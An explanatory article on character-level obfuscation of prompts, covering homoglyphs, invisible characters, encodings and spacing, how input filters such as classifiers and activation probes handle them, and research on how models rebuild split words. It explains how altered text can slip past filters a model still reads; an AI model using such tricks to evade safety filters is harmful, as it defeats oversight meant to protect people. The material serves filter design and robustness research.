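# Character-level obfuscation of prompts: why language models can still read altered text and how input filters handle it

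## How a prompt is stored, split into tokens and filtered

Character-level obfuscation changes the characters of a text while leaving its wording recoverable by some reader. A writer may swap a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet, put spaces inside a word, insert characters that take up no room on the screen, or rewrite a passage in a scheme such as Base64, which represents any data using 64 plain characters. This matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because two pieces of software usually process each prompt. An input filter first inspects the prompt, and blocks or redirects it if it appears to ask for something harmful. The model then answers prompts that pass the filter. If the model can read an altered request but the filter can't, a harmful one may get through. If the filter flags harmless text merely because its characters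 are odd, it obstructs people who weren't trying to hide anything.

Look-alike letters and invisible characters often get into text by accident. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models and test questions for studying how software splits text, attributes them to copying between systems and encoding errors as well as malice.

Filters can now determine who gets access to a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

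### From the screen to the bytes

Computers store the characters shown on a screen as numbers. Unicode, the international standard for text, assigns each character a number called its code point, written as "U+" followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, where A to F stand for ten to fifteen). The Latin letter a is U+0061, while the Cyrillic letter а, which looks the same in most fonts, is U+0430.

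To store or send a code point, software turns it into bytes, units of eight bits that can each take 256 values. The usual rule, UTF-8, uses one byte for unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation, and two to four bytes for everything else. Cyrillic letters such as U+0430 take two. In binary, U+0430 is 10000110000. UTF-8 puts the first five of those bits after the prefix 110 and the other six after the prefix 10, giving 11010000 10110000, or D0 B0 in hexadecimal.

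The word "garden" shows the effect of a single swap:

| | With Latin a | With Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | garden | gаrden |
| Second code point | U+0061 | U+0430 |
| Number of code points | 6 | 6 |
| Bytes | 67 61 72 64 65 6E | 67 D0 B0 72 64 65 6E |
| Number of bytes | 6 | 7 |

Two versions of a word can look the same to a person but be stored as different numbers. A plain search compares those numbers, so a search for the first version will not find the second.

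### From bytes to tokens

Before text enters a language model's network, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each with a whole number from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a row in its embedding table, and passes the row, a long list of values adjusted during training, to the network. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) illustrates this with a vocabulary of 65 single characters and a table of 65 rows. Latin a and Cyrillic а would have separate rows. Because the numbers don't encode what a character looks like, any similarity between those rows would have to come from training.

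Most current models use pieces larger than single characters, and the most common way of choosing them is byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression method. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats these steps for a chosen number of merges, which is its only setting.

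Suppose a toy corpus contains "garden" five times, "warden" twice, "den" twice, and "pen" and "car" once each, ignoring the end-of-word symbol that the 2015 version adds. The most common pair is "e" and "n", which occurs ten times, so the first merge produces "en". The second merge joins "d" and "en" into "den" (nine occurrences), and the third joins "a" and "r" into "ar" (eight). The fourth joins "ar" and "den" into "arden" (seven), and the fifth adds the "g" to make "garden" (five). After these merges, "garden" is one symbol, but "warden" is still split into "w" and "arden" because it occurs less often.

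To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The word "garden" with a Latin a becomes a single token. With a Cyrillic а, the first two merges still produce "den", but the third fails because it needs a Latin a before the r. The fourth and fifth depend on the third, so they fail too. This leaves four pieces, g, а, r and "den", or five if the vocabulary has no entry for the Cyrillic letter and the tokenizer has to represent it as the two bytes D0 and B0. The tokenizer has no merge for the mixed string because it was too rare in the training text.

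Real tokenizers work the same way on a larger scale. The one OpenAI built for GPT-2 turns the 17 characters of "This is some text" into four tokens, one for each word. Most tokenizers also cut a text at its spaces before they merge anything, so even a pair as common as "New York" can't become one token, as Altıntaş and colleagues point out. A misplaced space therefore forces a new split. Their example is the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) with a spacing error in it. The tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, returns gün, s, ay, ısı (without the marks it uses for continued words). The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 returns gü, ns, ay, ısı, which splits even the word for "day".

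Tokenizers differ in how they handle characters missing from their vocabularies. Of the 14 that TokSuite compares, 11 fall back on bytes, so they can encode any text. ByT5 uses only bytes and has a vocabulary of 259 entries, while the largest vocabularies have about 256,000. The mBERT tokenizer replaces a missing character with a general "unknown" marker, and TokenMonster ignores the character. Some tokenizers also normalise the text first, rewriting variant characters into a standard form, while others process it unchanged.

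A tokenizer seems to split Cyrillic text into fewer tokens when more of its merges are Cyrillic. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) counts the tokens in twelve Ukrainian legal terms. Llama 3.3 uses 3.6 tokens per word on average and the Chinese model Qwen3 uses 6.6, although Qwen3 has the larger vocabulary (151,000 entries against 128,000). The paper attributes the gap to the share of merges that each tokenizer devotes to Cyrillic. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) tests a version of that idea on seven commercial tokenizers and finds a correlation in the expected direction (−0.54), but with so few cases it is not statistically significant. Llama 4 has the lowest overhead for Ukrainian relative to English (1.68 times) with only 1,439 Cyrillic entries, so the number of entries is not the only factor. More Cyrillic merges would probably help little with a stray Cyrillic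 letter inside an English word, since a tokenizer learns those merges from Cyrillic words and they don't join а to a Latin r.

### Four kinds of input filter

A prompt reaches the model together with whatever the application adds to it. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a check. Developers place four main kinds of filter along this path, and not all of them work from the same layer of the text.

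| Kind of filter | What it takes as input | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern list | The characters or bytes of the prompt | Before the main model |
| Small trained classifier | The prompt, split by the classifier's own tokenizer | Before the main model or alongside it |
| Probe | The main model's internal activations | Inside the main model's pass over the prompt |
| Language model as judge | The prompt plus instructions, split by the judge's tokenizer | Before the main model or alongside it, often for doubtful cases only |

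The simplest filter is a pattern list, which compares the prompt with stored words or search expressions and flags any match. It takes very little computation, and anyone can check afterwards which entry matched. But it doesn't account for context, so an entry for "kill" will flag a prompt from a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process.

A small trained classifier is a neural network, often a compact language model retrained on labelled examples to produce a score instead of text. If the score passes a threshold, the system acts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one in daily use. Staff write rules for what falls in and out of scope, develop training data from those rules and train the classifier on that data. When the classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Some classifiers also score the reply.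 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first assesses the request alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens, taking the request into account.

Trained filters like these do not always agree with one another. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guard models (classifiers that screen chatbot traffic) on the same sentences. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard score 0.60. Llama-Guard scores 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

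A probe needs more explanation, because it never handles the text at all. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the basic linear form that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out, the developer picks a layer in the middle of the model and learns one list of weights *w* and a constant *b*. For a prompt of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the probe computes

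score = σ( (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*ⱼ + *b* )

Here *w*·*x*ⱼ multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A score above the threshold counts as a flag. Because the formula averages over tokens, a long harmless text can dilute the effect of a short harmful passage on the score. One of the team's improved designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average.

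A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the main model has to compute anyway. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that their best probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model judge, and the company has put probes of this sort into its Gemini models. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a larger gap, about a millionfold. It also finds that a probe does better if the developer appends an instruction to classify the request. The instruction helps to rank hostile inputs above harmless ones even when it only offers a choice between A and B, without naming a criterion. Naming the real criterion improves precision where false alarms have to be rare.

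The last kind of filter uses a language model as a judge. The developer writes instructions, such as "decide whether this request seeks help with a cyberattack", adds the user's text, runs a general-purpose model on both and extracts the verdict from its answer. The model needs no special training, and its broad abilities help it handle unfamiliar kinds of input better. But a judge about as capable as the main model could double the cost of every exchange.

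Developers therefore combine different kinds of filter. In a cascade, a filter that uses little compute checks all the traffic and passes on only the cases it can't decide. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a judge. When the judge decided about 8% of cases, the probe and judge together made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. Cunningham and colleagues' production system uses a linear probe in its first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier in its second.

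### Counting a filter's mistakes

Two rates describe how well a filter works. The true positive rate is the share of hostile inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them hostile. If it flags 90 of the hostile prompts and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%.

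Of the 189 flags, 99, more than half, fell on harmless prompts. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts were hostile, the same two rates would give 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Hostile prompts are a small minority in most services, so designers care a great deal about keeping the false positive rate well below 1%.

Lowering the threshold catches more hostile prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost every question in the field, accepting many false positives for a time. The retrained version of August 2026 reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. To reduce fallbacks this much and still catch hostile prompts, a classifier has to get better at telling them from harmless ones, because raising the threshold alone would let more of both through.

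Companies often publish a different figure, the share of all traffic that a filter flags, because nobody has labelled every real conversation as hostile or harmless. If *h* is the hostile share of the traffic, then

share flagged = true positive rate × *h* + false positive rate × (1 − *h*)

which comes to 1.89% in the first example above. When *h* is tiny, the share flagged is close to the false positive rate. The first version of Anthropic's system, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing cost. Its successor flagged 0.05% of production traffic, as Cunningham and colleagues report. The figure in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), under 5% of sessions, does not belong in the same series: a session can contain many requests, and those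 safeguards covered far more subjects.

Both rates also depend on the text used in the test. Kramár and colleagues measured errors separately for short prompts, long prompts, conversations of several turns and known attempts to get around safeguards, and found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Errors on text with altered characters should likewise be measured separately. If the imaginary filter above flagged 60 of 100 hostile prompts containing look-alike letters, its true positive rate on such text would be 60%, regardless of its rate on ordinary spelling. Its false positive rate would have to be measured on harmless prompts containing the same kind of letters.

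## Kinds of character-level change, and who can still read each

A person may be able to read an altered text that a program can't, or the reverse, so any claim that a change preserves meaning has to name a reader. A change *T* to the characters of a text *x* produces an altered text *T*(*x*). *T* preserves the meaning of *x* for a reader *R* if *R* takes *T*(*x*) to mean what *x* means.

Four kinds of reader matter for prompts. A person looking at a screen recognizes letters by their shapes. A person sounding out the words relies on pronunciation, so "tonite" works as well as "tonight". A program with a fixed rule, such as a word search, compares code points, and it treats two texts as saying the same thing only in the sense that it produces the same output for both. A language model processes tokens, and the practical test is whether it answers the altered question as it would the original.

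Whether a reader can recognize altered text depends on the form in which the reader receives it. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), for example, describes speech software that listens for a keyword the user has typed. The software turns the typed keyword into a picture of its letters, so swapping in a look-alike letter from another alphabet barely changes the picture. Systems that work from speech sounds or byte-pair tokens convert the altered keyword into a different sequence that doesn't preserve the visual resemblance.

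Some changes mislead a language model but not a human reader. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) puts look-alike letters into homework questions so that students have to solve them without a chatbot. The altered questions look normal to students but misled current models on a set of problems from an introductory course.

People and models can also disagree about whether an edited text keeps its meaning. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogued 68 text edits and used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether edited texts still meant the same. Layout changes scored a perfect 1.00 and word edits scored 0.74. Character edits scored low, although Tran expects a person to recover the same meaning from them. Both judgments can be right if meaning depends on the reader. However, the test used only six source texts, and the model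 accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did", so the scores are a rough guide even to that one model.

Linguists who count words in large collections of text had already encountered differences between what people read and what software processes. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, separates what the author wrote, what the reader sees, what the file contains and what the researcher expects the software to find. His example is a short sentence with emoji and decorative letters. A person counts eight items, one standard program counts nine, and two others count thirteen.

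### Domain names and spam

Look-alike characters were a security problem well before chatbots. In December 2001 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher, of the Technion in Israel, described what they called the homograph attack, and demonstrated it by registering a version of microsoft.com containing Cyrillic letters. In 2005 a demonstration at a hacker conference did the same with a link that appeared to lead to PayPal. The attack deceived people because the address looked genuine to them, while the system that looks up addresses treated it as a different name. Typosquatters, who register misspelled addresses, rely on people mistyping an address rather than misreading it. Registries and browser makers responded to look-alikes mainly by prohibiting names that mix alphabets.

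Spammers misspelled words that mail filters blocked, writing something like "fr3e m0ney", so that the filter's word list would miss the offer but a customer could still read it. A disguised prompt is more like spam than like a false domain name, which is meant to deceive people. It also has to get past a filter and stay readable, but to a language model instead of a customer.

### Five classes of change

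If a fixed rule can undo a change, a filter can apply the rule before checking the text. A rule *F* exactly reverses a change *T* if *F*(*T*(*x*)) = *x* for every text *x*. No rule can do that if *T* turns two different texts into the same one. Dropping vowels, one of Tran's edits, turns "hello", "hall", "hill" and "hull" all into "hll". A person picks the right word from the context, which a fixed rule doesn't use. A useful rule must also leave unaltered text unchanged, and several simple rules fail to do so.

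The table applies each class of change to the word "garden". The token counts use the five toy merges from the earlier example, which make the unaltered word a single token. Real tokenizers would give different counts.

| Class | Example | What happens to the code points | Tokens | Who can still read it | Can a fixed rule reverse it exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and scrambled letters | gardne | The writer replaces, adds, drops or reorders letters | 5 | Most people | No: one misspelling can come from several words |
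| Letter substitution: homoglyph | gаrden (Cyrillic а) | A look-alike takes a letter's place | 4 | People looking at the screen, usually without noticing | Yes in purely English text, no in text that also contains real Cyrillic |
| Letter substitution: digit for letter | g4rden | A digit takes a letter's place | 4 | People who know the habit | No: some digits are meant as digits |
| Letter substitution: alphabet shift | hbsefo (each letter moves on by one) | Every letter changes | 6 | A program that has the shift; few people at sight | Yes |
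| Whitespace | gar den | The writer adds, removes or swaps spaces | 3, not counting the space | Most people | Not if spaces are missing or extra; nearly always if one kind replaces another |
| Invisible characters | garden, with U+200B after the r | Extra code points appear between the letters | 4 | People looking at the screen, who see no difference | Yes in most English text, no in Persian |
| Encoded span | Z2FyZGVu (Base64) | A new string replaces the whole span | 8 | A program that has the scheme; few people | Yes, if the program can tell where the span begins and ends |

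A plain search for "garden" misses every example in the table. Language models can read some examples from every class, but their reliability depends on the model and the amount of change.

**Typing errors** follow the keyboard. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, describe four kinds, which they illustrate with the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously":

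- replacement ("ideaa"), where the finger usually lands on a neighbouring key
- insertion ("greenm"), where it presses a neighbouring key as well
- deletion ("Coorless"), where a keypress goes missing
- transposition ("furioulsy"), which often happens when the two hands get out of step

Their program for generating realistic errors transposes two letters only if different hands type them. It chooses words with probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get an error as a four-letter word.

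As a check on the result, at least 15 people per language judged whether the errors in a set of sentences looked natural. English speakers accepted an average of 10.0 sentences out of 15 when the errors were based on the keyboard layout, and 4.8 when they were not. In Arabic, the keyboard made no significant difference (6.0 against 6.6). The test did not measure whether participants could read the sentences.

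Some mistakes produce another correctly spelled word. Tran's catalogue includes "their" for "there" and "its" for "it's". A program that checks each word against a dictionary does not flag either.

**Letter substitution** ranges from invisible to obvious. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) divides look-alike strings into three groups. In the first, both strings use the same alphabet. For example, the Croatian word "ljeto" (summer) can begin with the two letters l and j or with a single character, ǉ, that looks like the pair. In the second, the strings differ in alphabet, as when one "paypal" is all Latin and the other contains a Cyrillic а. The third is a special case of the second in which each string uses only one alphabet, such as "scope" in Latin letters and "ѕсоре" in Cyrillic ones. A check for mixed alphabets would flag neither version of "scope".

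Digit substitutions are easier to notice than homoglyphs, which in the Pixel-KWS tests look almost identical to the letters they replace. A person can read "g4rden" only by recognising that the 4 stands for an A. A rule that turns every 3 into an e will repair "gard3n" but also change "3 eggs" to "e eggs". Text written with an alphabet shift looks nothing like the original, but it is the easiest of the three to reverse because each letter has exactly one replacement.

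**Whitespace** changes include putting a space inside a word, joining two words and using an unusual kind of space. The no-break space (U+00A0) is as wide as an ordinary space but prevents a line break there. Converting it to an ordinary space changes little except line breaks. Restoring a missing space is harder, since "nowhere" may have been "now here".

The order of edits can matter too. In Tran's example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", where the second capital still marks the word boundary. Removing the space before capitalising gives "Helloworld", which doesn't mark the boundary.

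**Invisible characters** usually disrupt how a program reads a text without changing how it looks to a person. In the table's example, the zero-width space prevents the last two merges that would have made "garden" one token. The right-to-left override, also invisible, instead makes the text harder for a person to read. Many viewers display the letters backwards, but the file keeps them in their normal order, so a program that ignores the override still finds the word.

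**Encoded spans** are passages rewritten in a published scheme such as Base64 or percent-encoding. Percent-encoding can turn "garden" into %67%61%72%64%65%6E. Almost nobody can read either form at sight, but a decoder recovers every byte.

### Techniques that look similar

Paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the message. In one of Tran's examples, a quick brown fox that jumps becomes a swift brown fox that leaps. A reader can't tell from the new sentence that the original said "quick", so paraphrase is not a character-level change as defined here. Translation is excluded for the same reason. Tran also puts paraphrases in a separate family and notes that they preserve meaning in a different sense from character edits.

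Researchers can also change how a text is split into tokens without changing any of its code points. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares this technique with typing errors, which change the visible text. The technique normally requires direct control over the model's input tokens, because a chatbot's tokenizer applies the canonical split to whatever a user types.

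Machine-optimised suffixes are strings that a search program finds by trying many combinations and keeping the ones that push a model towards a particular answer. They often look like nonsense, and there is no original wording for a reader to recover. They therefore don't meet the definition, which requires an original text *x* as well as an altered text *T*(*x*).

A message written entirely in invisible characters is harder to classify. A program or a model may recover its wording, which would seem to satisfy the definition, but a person looking at the screen sees no message. In the class above, the visible letters carry the message and the invisible characters only interrupt it. Tran's catalogue includes hidden instructions for defensive testing but marks them out of scope because they add to the text instead of restating it. They belong with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions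 in material that another person will give to a model.

### Hard cases

The five classes describe edits, but the presence of a character doesn't prove that someone edited the text. Ordinary Russian prose is full of letters that look Latin. The Russian word сор ("litter") looks exactly like the English word "cop", and a rule that converts Cyrillic look-alikes into Latin letters would replace the Russian word with the English one. The Unicode Consortium warns that a test for look-alikes written wholly in another alphabet will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings, and it suggests using the context. The Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is reasonable in a web address that ends in the Cyrillic .рф, but a browser might warn about it before .com.

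Decorative letters are just as ordinary on social media. Di Cristofaro describes their use there as widespread and says their look helps build a brand's identity. He studied a year of Instagram posts by 13 fashion brands. Spacing can carry meaning too. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* notes that German and Russian use wider gaps between letters for emphasis, which people sometimes imitate in plain text by typing spaces.

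The same chapter lists everyday uses for invisible characters. Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese are written without visible spaces between words, and the zero-width space marks where software may break a line. A soft hyphen marks where a long word may be divided. The strongest argument against simply deleting such characters comes from Persian. Its letters join up as in handwriting, and the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops two adjacent letters from joining. In one six-letter Persian word, inserting it changes the meaning from "names of" to "a letter". Persian readers see its effect on the surrounding letters, so a rule that removes it changes what they read.

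The related zero-width joiner (U+200D) holds many emoji together. A man, a joiner and a rocket make a male astronaut, and a black flag, a joiner and a skull and crossbones make a pirate flag. Without the joiner, the reader sees a separate flag and skull. According to the Unicode Consortium, a device with no picture for the combination may also display the two separately, with no sign that they belong together. Software can mishandle these sequences even in text that nobody has obfuscated. Di Cristofaro tested a file of 5,034 emoji entries in the text-analysis program Sketch Engine, which counted the joiner as a separate item 1,639 times.

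A blind person who types with a screen reader, which reads text aloud, may check a sentence by ear. "Their" and "there" sound the same, so that person can't hear when one replaces the other, though a sighted reader may notice the mistake. A sighted reader won't notice a Cyrillic а in "garden", but a screen reader works from the code points and may mispronounce the word or spell it out. Neither error is evidence that the writer meant to hide something, and someone who relies on a screen reader has no easy way to find out what a filter objected to.

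In source code, whitespace can be part of the meaning. Tran notes that swapping spaces for tabs may matter there, and the programming language Python uses the indentation of a line to decide which instructions belong together:

```
if raining:
    close_windows()
    take_umbrella()
```

Removing the four spaces before the last line changes none of the words, and a person skimming the code might not notice, but Python would now run `take_umbrella()` whatever the weather. A cleaning rule that removed the spaces at the start of every line would do little harm to an email, but it would stop this program from running.

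## How a language model recovers words from broken-up text

Most character-level changes split a word that would normally be one token into several. Replacing the "a" in "garden" with a Cyrillic "а" splits the word into four tokens under the toy tokenizer, and those four tokens may never have appeared in that order in a model's training data. If the model still answers a question about gardens correctly, it must have put the word back together somewhere between input and output. Since 2024, researchers have learned a good deal about where and how this happens.

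A look-alike letter breaks up a word and also puts a foreign character into it. Researchers can study the first effect separately by bypassing the tokenizer and giving the model unaltered text split into tokens in an unusual way.

### Splitting text without altering it

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models of similar size: Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. The number before the B is the size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each model took 20 standard tests three times, first with canonical tokenization, then with the text split into tokens at random, and then with one token per character.

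A word of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps between its letters, and each gap can be cut or left alone, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the word, which is 4 for "cat" and 32 for "garden". The team's program excluded splits with pieces missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary and chose among the rest with equal probability, without changing the text.

| Score (%) | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
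|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science), canonical | 94.4 | 91.3 | 85.4 |
| ARC-Easy, random split | 92.2 | 78.7 | 48.4 |
| ARC-Easy, single characters | 90.8 | 69.8 | 36.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), canonical | 87.3 | 82.0 | 73.9 |
| GSM8K, random split | 81.2 | 70.3 | 50.8 |
| GSM8K, single characters | 78.8 | 66.0 | 38.1 |
| Share of usual performance kept over all 20 tests, random split | 93.4 | 87.7 | 73.1 |
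| Share of usual performance kept over all 20 tests, single characters | 90.8 | 79.4 | 62.0 |

The averages overstate how much of its performance OLMo keeps, because they include points it could get by guessing. ARC-Easy questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. When the input was split into single characters, OLMo kept 43% of its usual ARC-Easy score, but only 19% of its margin over guessing (11.4 of 60.4 points).

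Zheng and colleagues point out that the three models rank in the same order on ordinary accuracy as on robustness, and suggest that stronger models generally cope better. Three models are too few to establish this, though later studies of larger and smaller versions of the same model support it. Performance also generally fell as the text was cut more finely, raising the number of tokens further above the canonical number.

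Splitting text into smaller pieces sometimes helps a model. When each character was its own token, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters in words and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. Letter counting may have improved because the split gives the model more direct access to the spelling.

A model's answers to broken-up text depend heavily on its stage of training. Developers first produce a base model by training it to continue all sorts of text, then train it further on example conversations. The base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 wrote near-gibberish when prompts were split into single characters, although some of it was relevant. One reply to a request for a recipe for guests mentioned "haviin gauests". The versions trained on conversations replied fluently.

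Two small tests suggest that Llama-3.1-8B can recover a word split into characters but treats the splitting as a misspelling. In the first, the model had to repeat a word given as single characters, correcting any typing errors. The base version was right 90.8% of the time and the conversational version 92.0%. In the second, it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split into characters. The two versions scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This may explain why a base model, which continues text in the style it finds, imitates the supposed mistakes. Training on conversations instead rewards a clean answer however the question is written.

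The base model repeats the right word nine times in ten, so the ability to recover words must come from pretraining.

### Where the pieces meet

Each of a language model's layers (Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32) adds to every token's list of activations in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network transforms each token's list separately. Because tokens in these models receive no information from later tokens, the last piece of a word is the first place where information about all its pieces can come together.

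*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports traces of whole words at that position. Its example is "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east". When a word was split into several tokens, information about the individual tokens was missing from the activations in later layers. The paper interprets this as a by-product of the model combining the pieces into one unit of meaning.

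In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2's activations represent the whole word after it has been split. They took words that the model normally handles as one token, split them (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and compared the activations at the last piece with every row of the model's embedding table. They counted a word as recovered if the nearest row was the one for the whole word. This happened for more than 80% of the words at layer 15, about halfway up the model, and for 93.2% in at least one layer.

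When the team added typing errors instead of splitting words, the best layer gave the right word only about 40% of the time, and 66% of the words appeared in at least one layer. A wrong letter seems to be much harder to handle than a split, because some of the pieces no longer belong to the word.

Many words have no row in the embedding table because the tokenizer always splits them. Kaplan and colleagues copied the activations from each such word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Llama 2 produced the right word from the activations of at least one layer in 77.4% of cases. It had never received such activations as input, so it apparently treated them as it would an ordinary word.

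### The recovery score

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, extended this approach to whole questions written one character per token. They call the process word recovery, and measure it at each layer as follows:

1. At every character, multiply the activations by the embedding table. This gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary.
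2. Keep the five entries with the highest scores.
3. Pool the entries from all characters into a set *P*.
4. Compare *P* with *T*, the set of different tokens that canonical tokenization would have produced.

The recovery score is the share of *T* that appears in *P*:

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

The paper's opening illustration uses the question "What is natural gas?". Suppose canonical tokenization gives five tokens: What, is, natural, gas and the question mark. The question takes 20 tokens when split into single characters, including spaces, so *P* can hold up to 100 entries at each layer. The values below are invented to show the arithmetic.

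| Layer | Tokens from *T* that appear in *P* | R |
|---|---|---|
| Input | ? | 1/5 = 20% |
| Early | What, is, ? | 3/5 = 60% |
| Middle | What, is, natural, ? | 4/5 = 80% |

The question mark counts from the start because it is a single character in both versions. Real scores probably include some such tokens, which need no recovery. R would also count "gas" if it appeared only among the entries for the final question mark, where it might have appeared by chance. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated a stricter score, which counts a token only if it appears among the entries for its own characters. The results were slightly lower but followed the same pattern across layers.

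They tested three models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range over the four sets, with R taken from whichever layer had the highest value.

| Model | Usual accuracy (%) | Points lost with single characters | Highest R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | 80.7–96.8 | 3.5–7.8 | 95.7–96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3–95.6 | 2.3–9.1 | 51.1–55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.9–88.6 | 30.8–35.8 | 55.9–71.2 |

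All three models recover at least half of the tokens. Longer tokens are harder to recover, especially for Qwen, whose score falls from 86% for tokens of two characters to 39% for tokens of five or more.

A high score does not guarantee good answers, though. Llama recovers more tokens than Qwen on every set of questions but still loses far more accuracy. The layer at which recovery happens may explain part of this. Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers, while Llama recovers about a quarter of them there and most of the rest only in its middle and late layers, which may be too late for the model to use them.

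### Does the model use the words it recovers?

Decoding can show that a word is present in a model's activations, but not that the answer depends on it. The model might work out its answer directly from the characters and represent the word only as a by-product. Researchers can test this by removing the word from the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

Yang and colleagues did this by subtraction. Each token in the vocabulary has a direction *w*, a list of numbers as long as the activations *h*. At every character of the word, they replaced *h* with

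h − ⟨h, w⟩ w

where ⟨h, w⟩ is the same sum of products as in the probe formula. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0). Then ⟨h, w⟩ is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, and the subtraction leaves (0, 4). The part of *h* that points towards the word has gone and the rest is unchanged (this works exactly if *w* has length 1). The team applied the subtraction from a chosen layer up to the last one and let the model answer.

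Subtracting the recovered words from the model's activations reduced accuracy substantially when the subtraction began in the early layers, where the words first appear. This suggests that the model uses these words and doesn't produce them only as a by-product. Accuracy hardly changed when the subtraction began in later layers, after the model had made use of the words, which makes it less likely that the drop came merely from altering the network's activations.

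Llama gave the clearest result. Removing the quarter of the tokens that it recovers early greatly reduced its accuracy, but starting the removal after the later wave of recovery barely reduced it, so the words it recovers late seem to be redundant.

A second experiment tested how the characters of a word combine by blocking attention between characters within each word and leaving all other attention intact. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery score for every model and every set of questions. Blocking it from the early layers onwards also reduced accuracy substantially, but starting in later layers had much less effect.

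The team also tried this on a single word. Given "What is the capital of France?" one character at a time, a model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When the team blocked attention only among the six letters of "France", that probability fell to 0.18, just ahead of "Rome" (0.17) and "Berlin" (0.12). The model still produced the names of capitals, so it had processed the rest of the question but lost track of which country it was about.

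### Inside the first layers

Yang and colleagues did not identify the exact components that rebuild a word. Busigin and Pinter (2026) identified them in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* for a simpler case, English words cut into two pieces, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They counted a word as rebuilt if the activations near the top of the network closely matched those for the intact word.

Where a word is split affects how well the model recovers it. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model continues much as it would after the whole word. When the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

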